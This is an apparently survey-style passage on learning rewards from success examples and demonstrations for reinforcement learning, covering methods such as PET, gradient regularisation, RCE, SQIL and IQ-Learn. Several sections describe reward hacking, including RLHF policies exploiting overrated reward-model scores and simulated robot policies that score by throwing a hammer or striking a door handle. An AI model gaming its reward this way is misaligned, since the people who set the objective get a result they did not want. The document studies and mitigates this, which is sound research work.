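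Most robot recordings show successes, so a reward model trained on them learns little about failure. Lee and colleagues made artificial failures from the successes by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. In a test on a smaller model of 4 billion parameters, adding these failures to the training data reduced the average scoring error from 1.45 points to 0.85. Even without them, the data included real failures from one type of robot, and on that robot the artificial failures made almost no difference.

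The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67 points, but its error was 1.39 points on recordings from one two-armed robot. A designer with an unusual robot would need to check the model's scores on that robot before training on them.

### Making a learned reward safer to optimise

A rule fails on cases that its writer did not think of, such as an unusual way of writing an angle or an input that no test covers. The mistake stays the same, and someone who finds it can often fix it with another line of code. A learned reward model fails on kinds of answers that were rare in its training data, and optimisation drives the policy towards those answers if the model scores them too high. One remedy is to lower the scores of answers that the data don't support.

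*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this after ordinary reward training. Its method, PET, repeatedly samples a set of answers, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer's. The model must also keep predicting the human comparisons well. This should lower the scores of overrated answers while preserving high scores that reflect real preferences.

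They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a language model judging how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without it | KL divergence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was only 0.6 points above the usual combination of an ordinary model and a penalty. The advantage was larger for continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the results were 98.3 per cent positive against 91.8. A divergence of 114 is very large, so moving far from the starting policy does not in itself ruin the result. The damage occurs when the reward model scores too highly what the policy finds there. Xu and colleagues used only small models and a fixed set of comparisons.

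Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the policy trains. They argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to the policy would lose much of the score. Good answers should be less fragile. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, therefore maximises

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\nabla J$ is its slope with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flat regions. On the maths problems from the start of this section, it improved on both an unprotected policy and one with a KL penalty:

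| Reward and policy size | No protection | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation helped under the rule, even though the policies were not fooling it, because the reward also gave points for using the right format. Format is easier to learn than maths, and unprotected policies concentrated on it too much. On a harder collection with a rule-based reward, the unprotected policy's accuracy on the hardest questions peaked at 15.2 per cent after 250 steps and then fell to 14.3 per cent. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2 per cent.

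The method also helped with a reward model trained on comparisons. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it beat reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. Ackermann and colleagues stopped each of these runs early, so the KL penalty improved on early stopping alone, which it did not do in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The method added little computation, because generating the answers took far longer than updating the policy.

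Gradient regularisation could backfire if a reward model gave high scores to a broad region of wrong answers, because it would steer the policy there. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen. But even with gradient regularisation, both policies trained on the judge finished below those trained on the rule without it.

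## How can examples of success replace the reward function?

An agent can learn from examples of success without a reward model for its policy to exploit. *Recursive classification of examples* (RCE) trains a classifier to predict whether an action will lead to success, and the policy chooses actions with a high predicted chance of success. The policy can still exploit errors in the classifier, but RCE depends on only one learned estimate, while a two-stage method learns a reward and then a Q-function, either of which can be wrong.

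### What the classifier predicts

Some states certainly solve the task and others only might, so Eysenbach and colleagues write $p(e=1\mid s)$ for the probability that state $s$ solves it. The agent should maximise the probability that the task is solved at a random time, which is $\Delta$ steps from now with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^\Delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.9$, that time is now with probability 0.1, one step later with probability 0.09, and two steps later with probability 0.081. An arm therefore does better if it opens the drawer sooner and keeps it open.

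The expression $p^\pi(e_+=1\mid s,a)$ denotes this chance if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. An ordinary algorithm could maximise it with the reward $(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1\mid s)$, but $p(e=1\mid s)$ is unknown. RCE instead trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to distinguish state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random from the agent's experience.

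Suppose one pair occurs 10 times in that experience and has a 0.9 chance of future success. It counts 9 times as a positive and 10 times as a negative, because the negatives include every pair, whether or not it leads to success. The best output is then 9/19, or 0.47. Dividing the output by one minus itself gives 9/10, the chance of success:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p^\pi(e_+=1\mid s,a)$$

### Labels without a record of the way there

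The difficulty is that nobody has a collection of actions known to lead to success. The examples show only the end of the task. Eysenbach and colleagues get around this in three steps. They first use Bayes' rule to replace the missing positives with ordinary pairs, each weighted by its chance of future success. Then they split that chance into success now and success later:

$$p^\pi(e_+=1\mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^\pi(e_+=1\mid s',a')\big]$$

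Finally, they estimate the first part from the success examples and the second from the classifier's own ratio at the next step, $w = C(s',a')/(1-C(s',a'))$. The classifier therefore maximises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\log C\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{experience}}\big[\gamma w\log C + \log(1-C)\big]$$

Each success example has label 1 and weight $1-\gamma$. Each ordinary step counts $\gamma w$ times as a positive and once as a negative, which is equivalent to label $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$ and weight $1+\gamma w$. A step to a state from which success is impossible has $w=0$, so its label is 0. The success examples don't include actions, so RCE samples actions for them from the current policy.

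Putting the ratio into the equation for success now and later gives

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

This is the usual Q-function equation with the success probability in place of the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the updates converge in problems small enough to store the classifier's outputs in a table. They also prove that, with a perfect classifier, switching to the actions with its highest output never makes the policy worse.

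For example, opening a drawer can be modeled as a chain of three states with a discount factor of 0.9. The gripper moves behind the handle, then pulls the drawer open, and the drawer stays open permanently.

| State | Ratio at next step, w | Label for an ordinary step | Correct ratio | Classifier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper in the air | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Gripper behind the handle | 1 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
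| Drawer open | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.50 |

The 0.81 is the chance that the random moment falls at least two steps ahead, when the drawer is open. In the last row, the success examples raise the output above the label. If an open drawer is equally common among the examples and in the experience, the weighted average of the labels is (0.1 × 1 + 1.9 × 0.474)/2, or 0.5.

The ratios approach these values gradually. If every ratio starts at 0, the first update raises the open drawer's ratio to 0.1 and the second to 0.19, and each earlier state lags one update behind the state that follows it. RCE speeds this up by averaging the one-step label with a label computed from the state ten steps ahead.

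In practice the ratio is not a true probability, because the final objective omits the overall rate of success, which multiplies the first term in the full derivation. If the drawer is open in a third of the experience and in all of the examples, every ratio in the table triples and the outputs become 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75. The ranking of actions stays the same, so the policy should not get worse. Eysenbach and colleagues list poor calibration as a limitation, and the missing factor may be one cause. They also tried capping the output at 0.5, the highest value their theory allows, and noticed no change.

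### What the examples cannot settle

Success examples show where the user succeeded, but not how often the user tried. Suppose a person tidying a room provides 80 examples of objects on a high shelf and 20 of objects on a low one. If the person tried the high shelf 80 times and the low shelf 20 times, both always worked. If the person tried the high shelf 160 times, it worked only half the time. The examples are identical in both cases. In symbols, with $U$ for the user,

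$$p(e=1\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(e=1)$$

and the data do not contain $p_U(s)$, how often the user visited each state.

RCE assumes that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's experience. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including VICE, implicitly rely on the same assumption. The assumption often fails when the person and the robot have different abilities. If the robot gets 80 per cent of its experience at the low shelf and 20 per cent at the high one, the high shelf gets a ratio of 0.8/0.2 and the low shelf 0.2/0.8. RCE would then rate the high shelf as 16 times as likely to count as success, although it may be much harder for the robot to reach.

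The alternative is to assume the visit frequencies that give the policy its lowest score, and to choose the policy that makes this lowest score as high as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best policy then matches its distribution of states as closely as it can to that of the examples, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance. If half the examples show each of two shelves, a policy that spends all its time at one shelf scores half as much as one that divides its time equally. The policy that visits both should still succeed if some of the examples are mislabelled.

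RCE seems to behave a little like this without any change, as long as it keeps collecting experience. In a simple navigation task with two groups of success examples, a version trained on fixed data went straight to the nearer group, while a version that collected new data with its current policy visited both. When the policy visits a state often, that state becomes common in the experience, which lowers the classifier's output there. The supporting proof is weak, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that the agent can spend every step in a successful state.

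### Ten tasks without a reward

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. In five, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, put the lid on a box or move an object between bins. In the other two, a robot hand had to open a door or hammer a nail.

Four of the competing methods, VICE, DAC, ORIL and PURL, learn a reward. ORIL and PURL allow for the agent's experience already containing some successes. For some of the four, the researchers also ran a version that trained the reward once and then froze it. The last competing method, SQIL, has no reward model and gives every success example a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0.

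RCE beat all of these methods, which made no progress on several tasks, including bin picking and hammering. They all solved a very simple reaching task, which makes it less likely that their failures came from faulty code.

Three more tasks used camera images. In the first two, the arm had to reach an object whose position or size changed between attempts. In the third, it had to clear an object off the table, and the researchers made the success examples by deleting the object from the scene. RCE learned to reach objects of new sizes even though it could never reproduce any of the example images exactly, so it had learned to do more than match a stored picture. The other methods made some progress on reaching but none on clearing. None of the methods, including RCE, could learn image versions of the seven harder tasks.

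### Was the missing reward model the reason?

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that RCE learns faster because it "cuts out the middleman", but their comparison does not isolate that cause. AIRL, DAC, ORIL, PURL and SQIL were designed for demonstrations, so the experiments used most of the competing methods outside their intended setting. VICE was designed for success examples, but the experiments ran it with the same algorithm as AIRL. SQIL also trained without the ten-step labels that RCE used, and RCE did much worse on pushing and drawer opening without them.

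A later test by other researchers reverses part of the result. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared RCE, DAC and SQIL on tasks that included most of the original ones. SQIL almost always beat RCE. It also beat a version of itself with a classification loss like RCE's, which suggests that this loss is a disadvantage. A poor reimplementation of RCE probably doesn't explain the result, because the original code did no better than their version on the original tasks.

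However, SQIL also beat DAC. In both studies, a method without a reward model outperformed the methods with one, but the best method differed between the studies. These results reasonably support learning the value function directly from success examples, but they give less support to the particular way RCE does it.

The door and hammer scores need some caution because Ablett and colleagues found that policies could score highly on both tasks by exploiting the simulator. One policy hit the door handle without grasping it, and another threw the hammer. Such movements would almost certainly damage real equipment, but examples of success don't rule them out because they show only the outcome, such as a driven nail, and not how to achieve it. Ablett and colleagues observed these exploits in their own policies, but Eysenbach and colleagues used the same versions of the two tasks.

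Giving RCE more information can also make it perform worse. It failed when Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with states drawn at random from full expert demonstrations, probably because RCE treats every example as a finished task, so a gripper halfway to the drawer counts as success. SQIL also did worse with these states, even though it was designed for demonstrations. Peak performance also fell when Ablett and colleagues added expert trajectories to their success examples. They suspect the agent collected reward at intermediate states without going on to finish the task.

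Eysenbach and colleagues found that RCE needed no regularisation. Gradient penalties, weight decay, input noise and other techniques that often stabilise a discriminator generally produced small gains. But RCE did worse with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.999.

### Learning from old recordings alone

RCE improves by practising, which can be expensive or dangerous on a real robot. Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, adapted the idea to a fixed set of recordings. Their method, LAEO, first ignores the task and trains a function $f(s,a,s_f)$ to tell states $s_f$ that really came later in a recording from states picked at random. A perfect $f$ measures how much more common a state becomes after a given action:

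$$e^{f(s,a,s_f)} = \frac{\text{probability of reaching } s_f \text{ after } (s,a)}{\text{overall frequency of } s_f}$$

The Q-value of an action is then proportional to the average of $e^f$ over the success examples. If an open drawer is three times as common as usual after the gripper hooks the handle, hooking the handle gets a score of 3. LAEO makes the same assumption as RCE about how often the user visited each state. Hatch and colleagues add that choosing a set of examples implicitly defines a reward function, because states that appear more often in the set get a higher reward.

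LAEO does not use its own predictions as training labels, so errors cannot build up from step to step as they can in RCE. But it predicts only what the policy that made the recordings would have done next, so a promising first move scores badly if that policy usually followed it with mistakes. LAEO can therefore improve on the recorded behaviour once, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

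On six simulated tasks, LAEO matched or beat ORIL and PURL, with large gains on three of them. In pushing a block from camera images, LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while ORIL got worse with fewer examples. This fits the argument for skipping the reward model, since a reward classifier has to learn what success looks like from the examples alone, while $f$ trains on all the recordings. When the gripper hid the block from the camera, LAEO succeeded in 51.9 per cent of attempts and ORIL in 33.9 per cent. Hatch and colleagues had predicted this advantage because LAEO does not update one estimate from the next, so the two kinds of method differ in more than whether they use a reward model. They did not test RCE or SQIL, which nobody had yet adapted to fixed recordings.

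Another method keeps the reward-like score but drops the value function. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) trains a discriminator to score how closely each recorded state resembles the success examples. It weights each recorded action by the discounted sum of these scores (suitably scaled) over the rest of its recording, then trains a policy to copy the actions in proportion to their weights. Actions on the way to success therefore get more weight, even if they happened long before it.

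In four tests with success examples, including opening a microwave and moving a kettle, this method slightly outperformed RCE and the other competitors on three and matched them on the fourth. It works only if the recordings already contain stretches of good behaviour. When they did, removing the value function worked at least as well as removing the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage may therefore add as much of the complexity that the direct route tries to avoid as learning the reward does.

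### Helping the agent find the first success

Success examples have the same weakness as a sparse reward, because they don't show the agent how to reach the goal. Ablett and colleagues point out that a picture of a loaded dishwasher gives no information about the long series of actions needed to load it. Their method, VPACE, adds examples of simpler tasks that are often part of the main one: reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each task has its own policy and Q-function. During training, a scheduler switches between the policies within a single attempt, and all of them learn from the whole attempt. After training, only the policy for the main task is used.

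The more varied experience caused a new problem. Estimated values for unfamiliar situations, such as grasping two blocks at once, rose above the value of success itself, and the policy went there instead. VPACE therefore adds a penalty to the Q-function's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},0)^2 + \max(Q_{\min}-Q(s,a),0)^2\big]$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the average estimated value of the success examples and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value possible given the rewards. The penalty is zero when the estimates are within this range. RCE does not need the penalty because the label for an ordinary step is always below 1, the label for a success example.

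Ablett and colleagues built VPACE on SQIL and tested it on 19 simulated tasks and two real ones. With VPACE, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. With plain SQIL, it learned neither. Collecting the 50 success examples for each real task and its simpler tasks took less than a minute. Without the penalty, performance on the harder block-handling tasks fell as training went on, but the penalty made no difference on most of the other tasks. Changing its strength $\lambda$ from 10 to 1 or 100 had no effect.

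VPACE learned the two hardest simulated tasks, unstacking and restacking blocks and inserting a block into a slot. Agents with the true sparse reward never succeeded at either, even with the same scheduler and simpler tasks. The success examples probably helped because the Q-function could learn from successful states before the agent had reached any. However, the designer now has to choose the simpler tasks and, in these experiments, some sensible sequences of them. This brings back some of the work of reward shaping, though the same four simpler tasks were used for every main task.

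### Success probabilities as rewards for robots

Researchers have returned to reward models, in a different form, for large robot policies first trained on demonstrations. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model called eVTA₀ to predict from the instruction and the last few camera images whether an attempt will succeed. The label for the final step is the outcome, 1 or 0. The label for each earlier step is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model, given the next image as well. This is close to RCE's recursion without discounting, but it uses recorded outcomes instead of success examples.

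RCE's policy would maximise such a prediction directly. Wu and colleagues instead turn the prediction $\hat p$ into a reward, $\hat p - 1$, and give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is never positive, so the robot gains nothing by dragging out an attempt. They trained one policy for 6,400 attempts with each of four rewards. On LIBERO-Long, the group of simulated tasks with the longest sequences of actions, the success rate changed as follows:

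| Reward | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| eVTA₀ | +10.8 points |
| Hand-written | +2.2 points |
| Success or failure only | −1.4 points |
| Robometer, a model that scores progress | −13.8 points |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, without discounting, the predicted probability is the value function for a success-or-failure reward. A standard algorithm already estimates that value during training, so a separate model may be unnecessary. In their test, performance declined over 1,280 attempts when training used only success or failure, but improved steadily when it used eVTA₀'s reward. However, they had already trained eVTA₀ on 1,600 recorded attempts from the same benchmark, which gave it information that the algorithm's own estimate lacked. The comparison also covers only one group of tasks and one random seed.

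The recursive labels helped the scores follow the course of a task much more closely. When Wu and colleagues labelled every step with the final outcome instead, the scores' correlation with the order of steps in a demonstration fell from 0.84 to 0.37, although this simpler version was slightly more accurate at the end of an attempt. The training also used more information than success or failure, because failed attempts that resembled successes received a final label above 0.

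A model trained this way can keep learning from the robot's new attempts. On a real arm, Wu and colleagues compared a reward model updated between two rounds of training with one trained once on the same amount of data:

| Successes in 50 attempts | Before training | Reward trained once | Reward updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a carrot from a moving conveyor | 32 | 36 | 42 |
| Place one shuttlecock on another | 30 | 39 | 43 |

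The updated reward did better on both tasks, but by only six attempts on one and four on the other, which is too few to be sure of the benefit.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, also learn from the outcomes of attempts, but without recursion. They train a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, and add its verdict to the sparse reward for success:

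$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{success}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\left(\log\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}\right)$$

The second term is AIRL's reward, except that the agent's own successes replace the demonstrations and the size of the reward is limited. They prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the chance of success, provided that actions have predictable results and exact counts of past visits replace the discriminator. On a real robot arm, this reward brought the success rate above 80 per cent on three tasks. With the sparse reward alone, the arm made no progress on two of them, including opening a drawer. A person had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, whereas RCE needs human input only once, before training.

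Tsao and colleagues also tried training the policy directly to choose the actions with the highest discriminator output. On seven simulated kitchen tasks, this did clearly worse than using the output as a reward. One likely reason is that the discriminator scores an action by how earlier attempts ended, much as LAEO does, while reinforcement learning can also account for how much better the current policy would do after that action.

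## How can an agent imitate demonstrations without a separate reward model?

Because a demonstration includes the expert's actions, an agent can learn a policy from it by ordinary supervised learning, with no reward, no Q-function and no practice. This method, *behavioural cloning*, makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising

$$-\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

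Cloning is simple and trains stably. But its loss covers only the states the expert visited, while the agent has to act in whatever states its own actions lead to.

### Why small mistakes grow

Suppose a robot arm trained by behavioral cloning makes a mistake on one step in 10,000, and each mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, from which it never recovers. If it fails every step from the mistake onward, it loses an average of half a step in a 100-step task and 48 steps in a 1,000-step task. Making the task 10 times as long increases the loss nearly 100 times.

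*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a very small environment. At the start, the correct action leads half the time to a state that the single demonstration never visits. One action leads from there back to the expert's route, but the demonstration doesn't show which one. Cloning scored 54 out of 100, while SQIL and IQ-Learn, which also learn from how the environment responds to actions, both scored 100.

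### A point for every step the expert took

Eysenbach and colleagues had used SQIL with success examples, but Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, designed it for demonstrations. It needs only small changes to an ordinary soft Q-learning program:

1. Put the demonstrations into the agent's store of past experience, with a reward of 1 for every step.
2. Let the agent act, and store each of its own steps with a reward of 0.
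3. Train the Q-function on batches drawn half from the demonstrations and half from the agent's steps.

The Q-function also assigns value to states that lead to the demonstrated ones. If following the expert's path is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.9, a state one step off the path is worth 9 and a state two steps off is worth 8.1. An agent that has strayed therefore has an incentive to return, unlike with cloning. It doesn't have to find the path by chance first, because it keeps replaying the demonstrations during training.

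The reward depends on who took the step, so once the agent starts to imitate well, the same action in the same state appears with both labels. The Q-function then learns from their average:

$$\frac{\text{expert's visits}}{\text{expert's visits} + \text{agent's visits}}$$

This is what a perfect GAIL discriminator would output. SQIL gets that number from the mixture of labels without training a discriminator, but it still falls as the agent improves. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled. Garg and colleagues object that, because the labels keep changing, the method has no fixed point to converge to and can become unstable near the end of training.

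The theoretical argument for SQIL is based on its similarity to cloning. Any Q-function implies a reward, which is its value at one step minus the discounted value of the next state. Cloning doesn't constrain these implied rewards. Reddy and colleagues show that adding a penalty on their squared size to the cloning loss gives nearly the same gradient as SQIL. The two gradients differ by a term that lowers the value of the starting state. This explains why SQIL should recover from mistakes better than cloning, but it doesn't prove that SQIL learns the expert's policy. In experiments on seven games and simulated robots, SQIL outperformed cloning and was competitive with GAIL.

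### Replacing the reward with a Q-function

ValueDICE, a 2020 method, removes the reward by a change of variables. Its target reward is $\log(\rho_E/\rho)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho$ are how often the expert and the agent take a given step. That reward maximises $-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[e^{-r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$. ValueDICE writes $r$ as $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$ and searches for $Q$ instead. Over a whole attempt the middle terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the agent's average becomes $(1-\gamma)$ times the Q-value at the start. The objective then no longer depends on the agent's own experience, so the method can train on recordings alone. However, the policy still has to minimise the objective that the Q-function maximises. Garg and colleagues also point out that the gradient estimates are biased, because the method takes the logarithm of an average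 that it can only estimate from samples.

Their own method, IQ-Learn, removes the contest between policy and Q-function. It starts from the maximum-entropy objective for inverse reinforcement learning, with a penalty $\psi$ on the reward:

$$\max_r\;\min_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r)$$

Solving this directly means searching for a reward and a policy together, the nested loop that makes inverse reinforcement learning slow. For a fixed policy, though, every reward function has exactly one soft Q-function, and every Q-function comes from exactly one reward:

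$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

A search over Q-functions therefore covers every possible reward. It also makes the inner problem trivial, because the best policy for a given $Q$ is already known: it picks actions in proportion to $\exp(Q)$. Putting that policy into the objective leaves only $Q$ to find:

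$$\max_Q\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's steps. The second lowers the value of the starting state $s_0$, which equals the agent's expected return plus its entropy bonus. The function $\phi$ contains the penalty. Garg and colleagues mostly use $\phi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$, which penalizes large rewards more strongly when $\alpha$ is smaller.

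Without the penalty on implied rewards, the values of successive states cancel along the expert's path, and IQ-Learn's objective reduces to the average of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. This difference equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the objective is the same as cloning's. IQ-Learn therefore differs from cloning only in the penalty, which ties the value of each state to the value of the next.

If a table stores a separate Q-value for every state and action, and $\phi$ never decreases, the objective is concave, so it has no false peaks where training could get stuck. The quadratic $\phi$ decreases for rewards above $2\alpha$. Garg and colleagues prove that the solution is still unique in that case, but the objective is less well behaved away from it. With a neural network, the guarantee no longer covers training, because the objective is concave in the Q-values but the Q-values are not a linear function of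 the network's weights. IQ-Learn also cannot sum exactly over a robot's continuous range of movements, so it again needs two networks. The second is trained as the policy, and training still moves both towards the same solution.

### One state and two actions

Suppose there is a single state and both actions lead straight back to it. The discount factor is 0.9, and the Q-values are 1 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so $V$ is log(3.72), or 1.31. Subtracting 0.9 × 1.31 from each Q-value gives the implied rewards:

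| Action | Q-value | Probability | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.73 | −0.18 |
| Second | 0 | 0.27 | −1.18 |

The state has a positive value even though both rewards are negative, because the policy also receives an entropy bonus. The average reward is −0.45 a step and the bonus is 0.58, so the net gain is 0.13 a step. Continued forever, this gives a discounted total of 1.31.

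Adding 1 to both Q-values leaves the policy unchanged but raises both rewards by 0.1. The expert's choices alone therefore can't determine the level of the reward, so the penalty has to set it.

The penalty also changes the policy. If an expert takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, cloning copies that figure exactly. Solving the IQ-Learn objective gives 78 per cent when $\alpha$ is 5 and 68 per cent when it is 0.5. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may stay close to the expert without quite matching it. Even without a reward model, how close it stays depends on the hyperparameter $\alpha$.

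### Strong results that others could not always repeat

In 2021 IQ-Learn set a new standard on the usual simulated robots. These are average scores after training on one demonstration:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,533 | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,098 | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 |
| Walker2d | 5,275 | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 |
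| Ant | 4,700 | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 |
| Humanoid | 5,313 | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 |

With 20 demonstrations, it also matched or came close to the expert on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, where GAIL played almost at random. The change to an existing soft Q-learning program took fewer than 15 lines of code. Most default settings worked, but Garg and colleagues had to tune the weight of the entropy bonus and used a policy learning rate ten times lower on complex tasks than on simple ones.

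Some of the competing methods may have been run with poor settings. In a test with ten demonstrations, cloning reached only 38 per cent of the expert's score on Hopper, whereas Hussenot and colleagues' cloned policies had reached 91 per cent.

Other researchers then had trouble with IQ-Learn. In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) ran the official code on Humanoid with three and with ten demonstrations, and it fell short of the expert's level in both cases. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) noted that the original experiments had used two versions of the algorithm, depending on the environment. When they ran both versions in every environment, one did poorly on Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated Atlas robot, three tasks where attempts often end early because the robot falls.

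### Keeping the implied rewards in bounds

Al-Hafez and colleagues traced part of the instability to the penalty. The theory behind IQ-Learn penalises the implied rewards only on the expert's steps. Under that penalty, the ideal reward for a step has no lower limit, so a step that the agent takes often and the expert almost never takes gets an enormous negative reward. The working code for robots had already added a penalty on the agent's own steps, because it performed better, but without any theory for it. Al-Hafez and colleagues supplied the theory and proved that this version keeps the ideal reward within fixed bounds. The table compares the ideal rewards. In both of the last two columns, the penalty on a step is half the square of its reward:

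| Expert's visits per visit by the agent | SQIL (average) | Penalty on expert's steps | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −99 | −0.98 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Each value in the last column is twice the SQIL value, minus 1. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that, apart from an entropy term, IQ-Learn with the wider penalty amounts to Q-learning with a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the agent's. This version of IQ-Learn is therefore almost the same as SQIL, although it is derived from inverse reinforcement learning.

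Fixed rewards make other problems easy to fix. IQ-Learn assigned zero value to everything after the end of an attempt, so an agent that fell over received only a single reward of −1. The new method, LS-IQ, treats the end as an absorbing state, as DAC does, so a fall that the expert never has is worth −100 at a discount factor of 0.99. LS-IQ also keeps its training targets between −100 and 100, and trains the Q-value of every expert step directly towards 100 instead of towards an estimate based on the next state.

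That last change had a large effect, although Al-Hafez and colleagues call it "only justified intuitively" and admit that it biases the method towards expert data. Their theory also requires an extra network for the correct policy update, but this made little difference. With 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn on six simulated robots. It handled missing expert actions by training a model to guess the action from two successive states. However, the researchers tuned the penalty strength and the entropy weight separately for each environment, so the method still needed the kind of tuning that a direct method was supposed to avoid.

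Karimi and Ebadzadeh argue that rewards of 1 and −1 are too rigid because they treat every task alike. Their method, RIZE, replaces them with two targets that it learns during training, $\lambda_E$ for the expert's steps and $\lambda_\pi$ for the agent's. The penalty becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(r-\lambda_E)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r-\lambda_\pi)^2\big]$$

and each target follows the average implied reward of its own group. RIZE therefore penalises how much rewards vary within a group, more than how large they are. It also learns the whole distribution of possible returns where other methods learn only the average.

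On Humanoid, RIZE was the only one of the four methods tested to reach the expert's level, and it needed three demonstrations. However, the graph shows only the best quarter of returns, so it is weak evidence of how a typical attempt performs. RIZE's moving targets also weaken the bounds that LS-IQ had established. In states that only the expert visits, the objective always favours a reward somewhat above the target, and the target then rises to follow it. This upward push is balanced only when the agent visits the same states. With ten demonstrations, the rewards did stabilise in the Half-Cheetah and Ant tasks.

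### Matching what the expert accumulates

Video and motion capture record an expert's movements but not the commands a robot would need to reproduce them. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) learn from such recordings by matching the agent's feature totals to the expert's, an older idea from Abbeel and Ng. They describe each state by a list of features and train a network to predict the agent's discounted future total of each feature. The network learns these totals, called *successor features*, in the same way as a Q-function, with one output per feature.

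Suppose the features are whether the drawer is open and whether the gripper is moving. The expert's totals are 60 and 20, and the agent's are 10 and 30. The differences are 50 and −10, so the agent should have the drawer open more and move the gripper less. These differences are also the weights of the reward that best separates the two behaviours, among all weighted sums of the features whose weights have the same overall size. An adversarial method would train a discriminator to find such a reward, but here subtraction is enough. The policy then improves by moving its totals toward the expert's. When the totals match, the differences are zero, and so is the reward.

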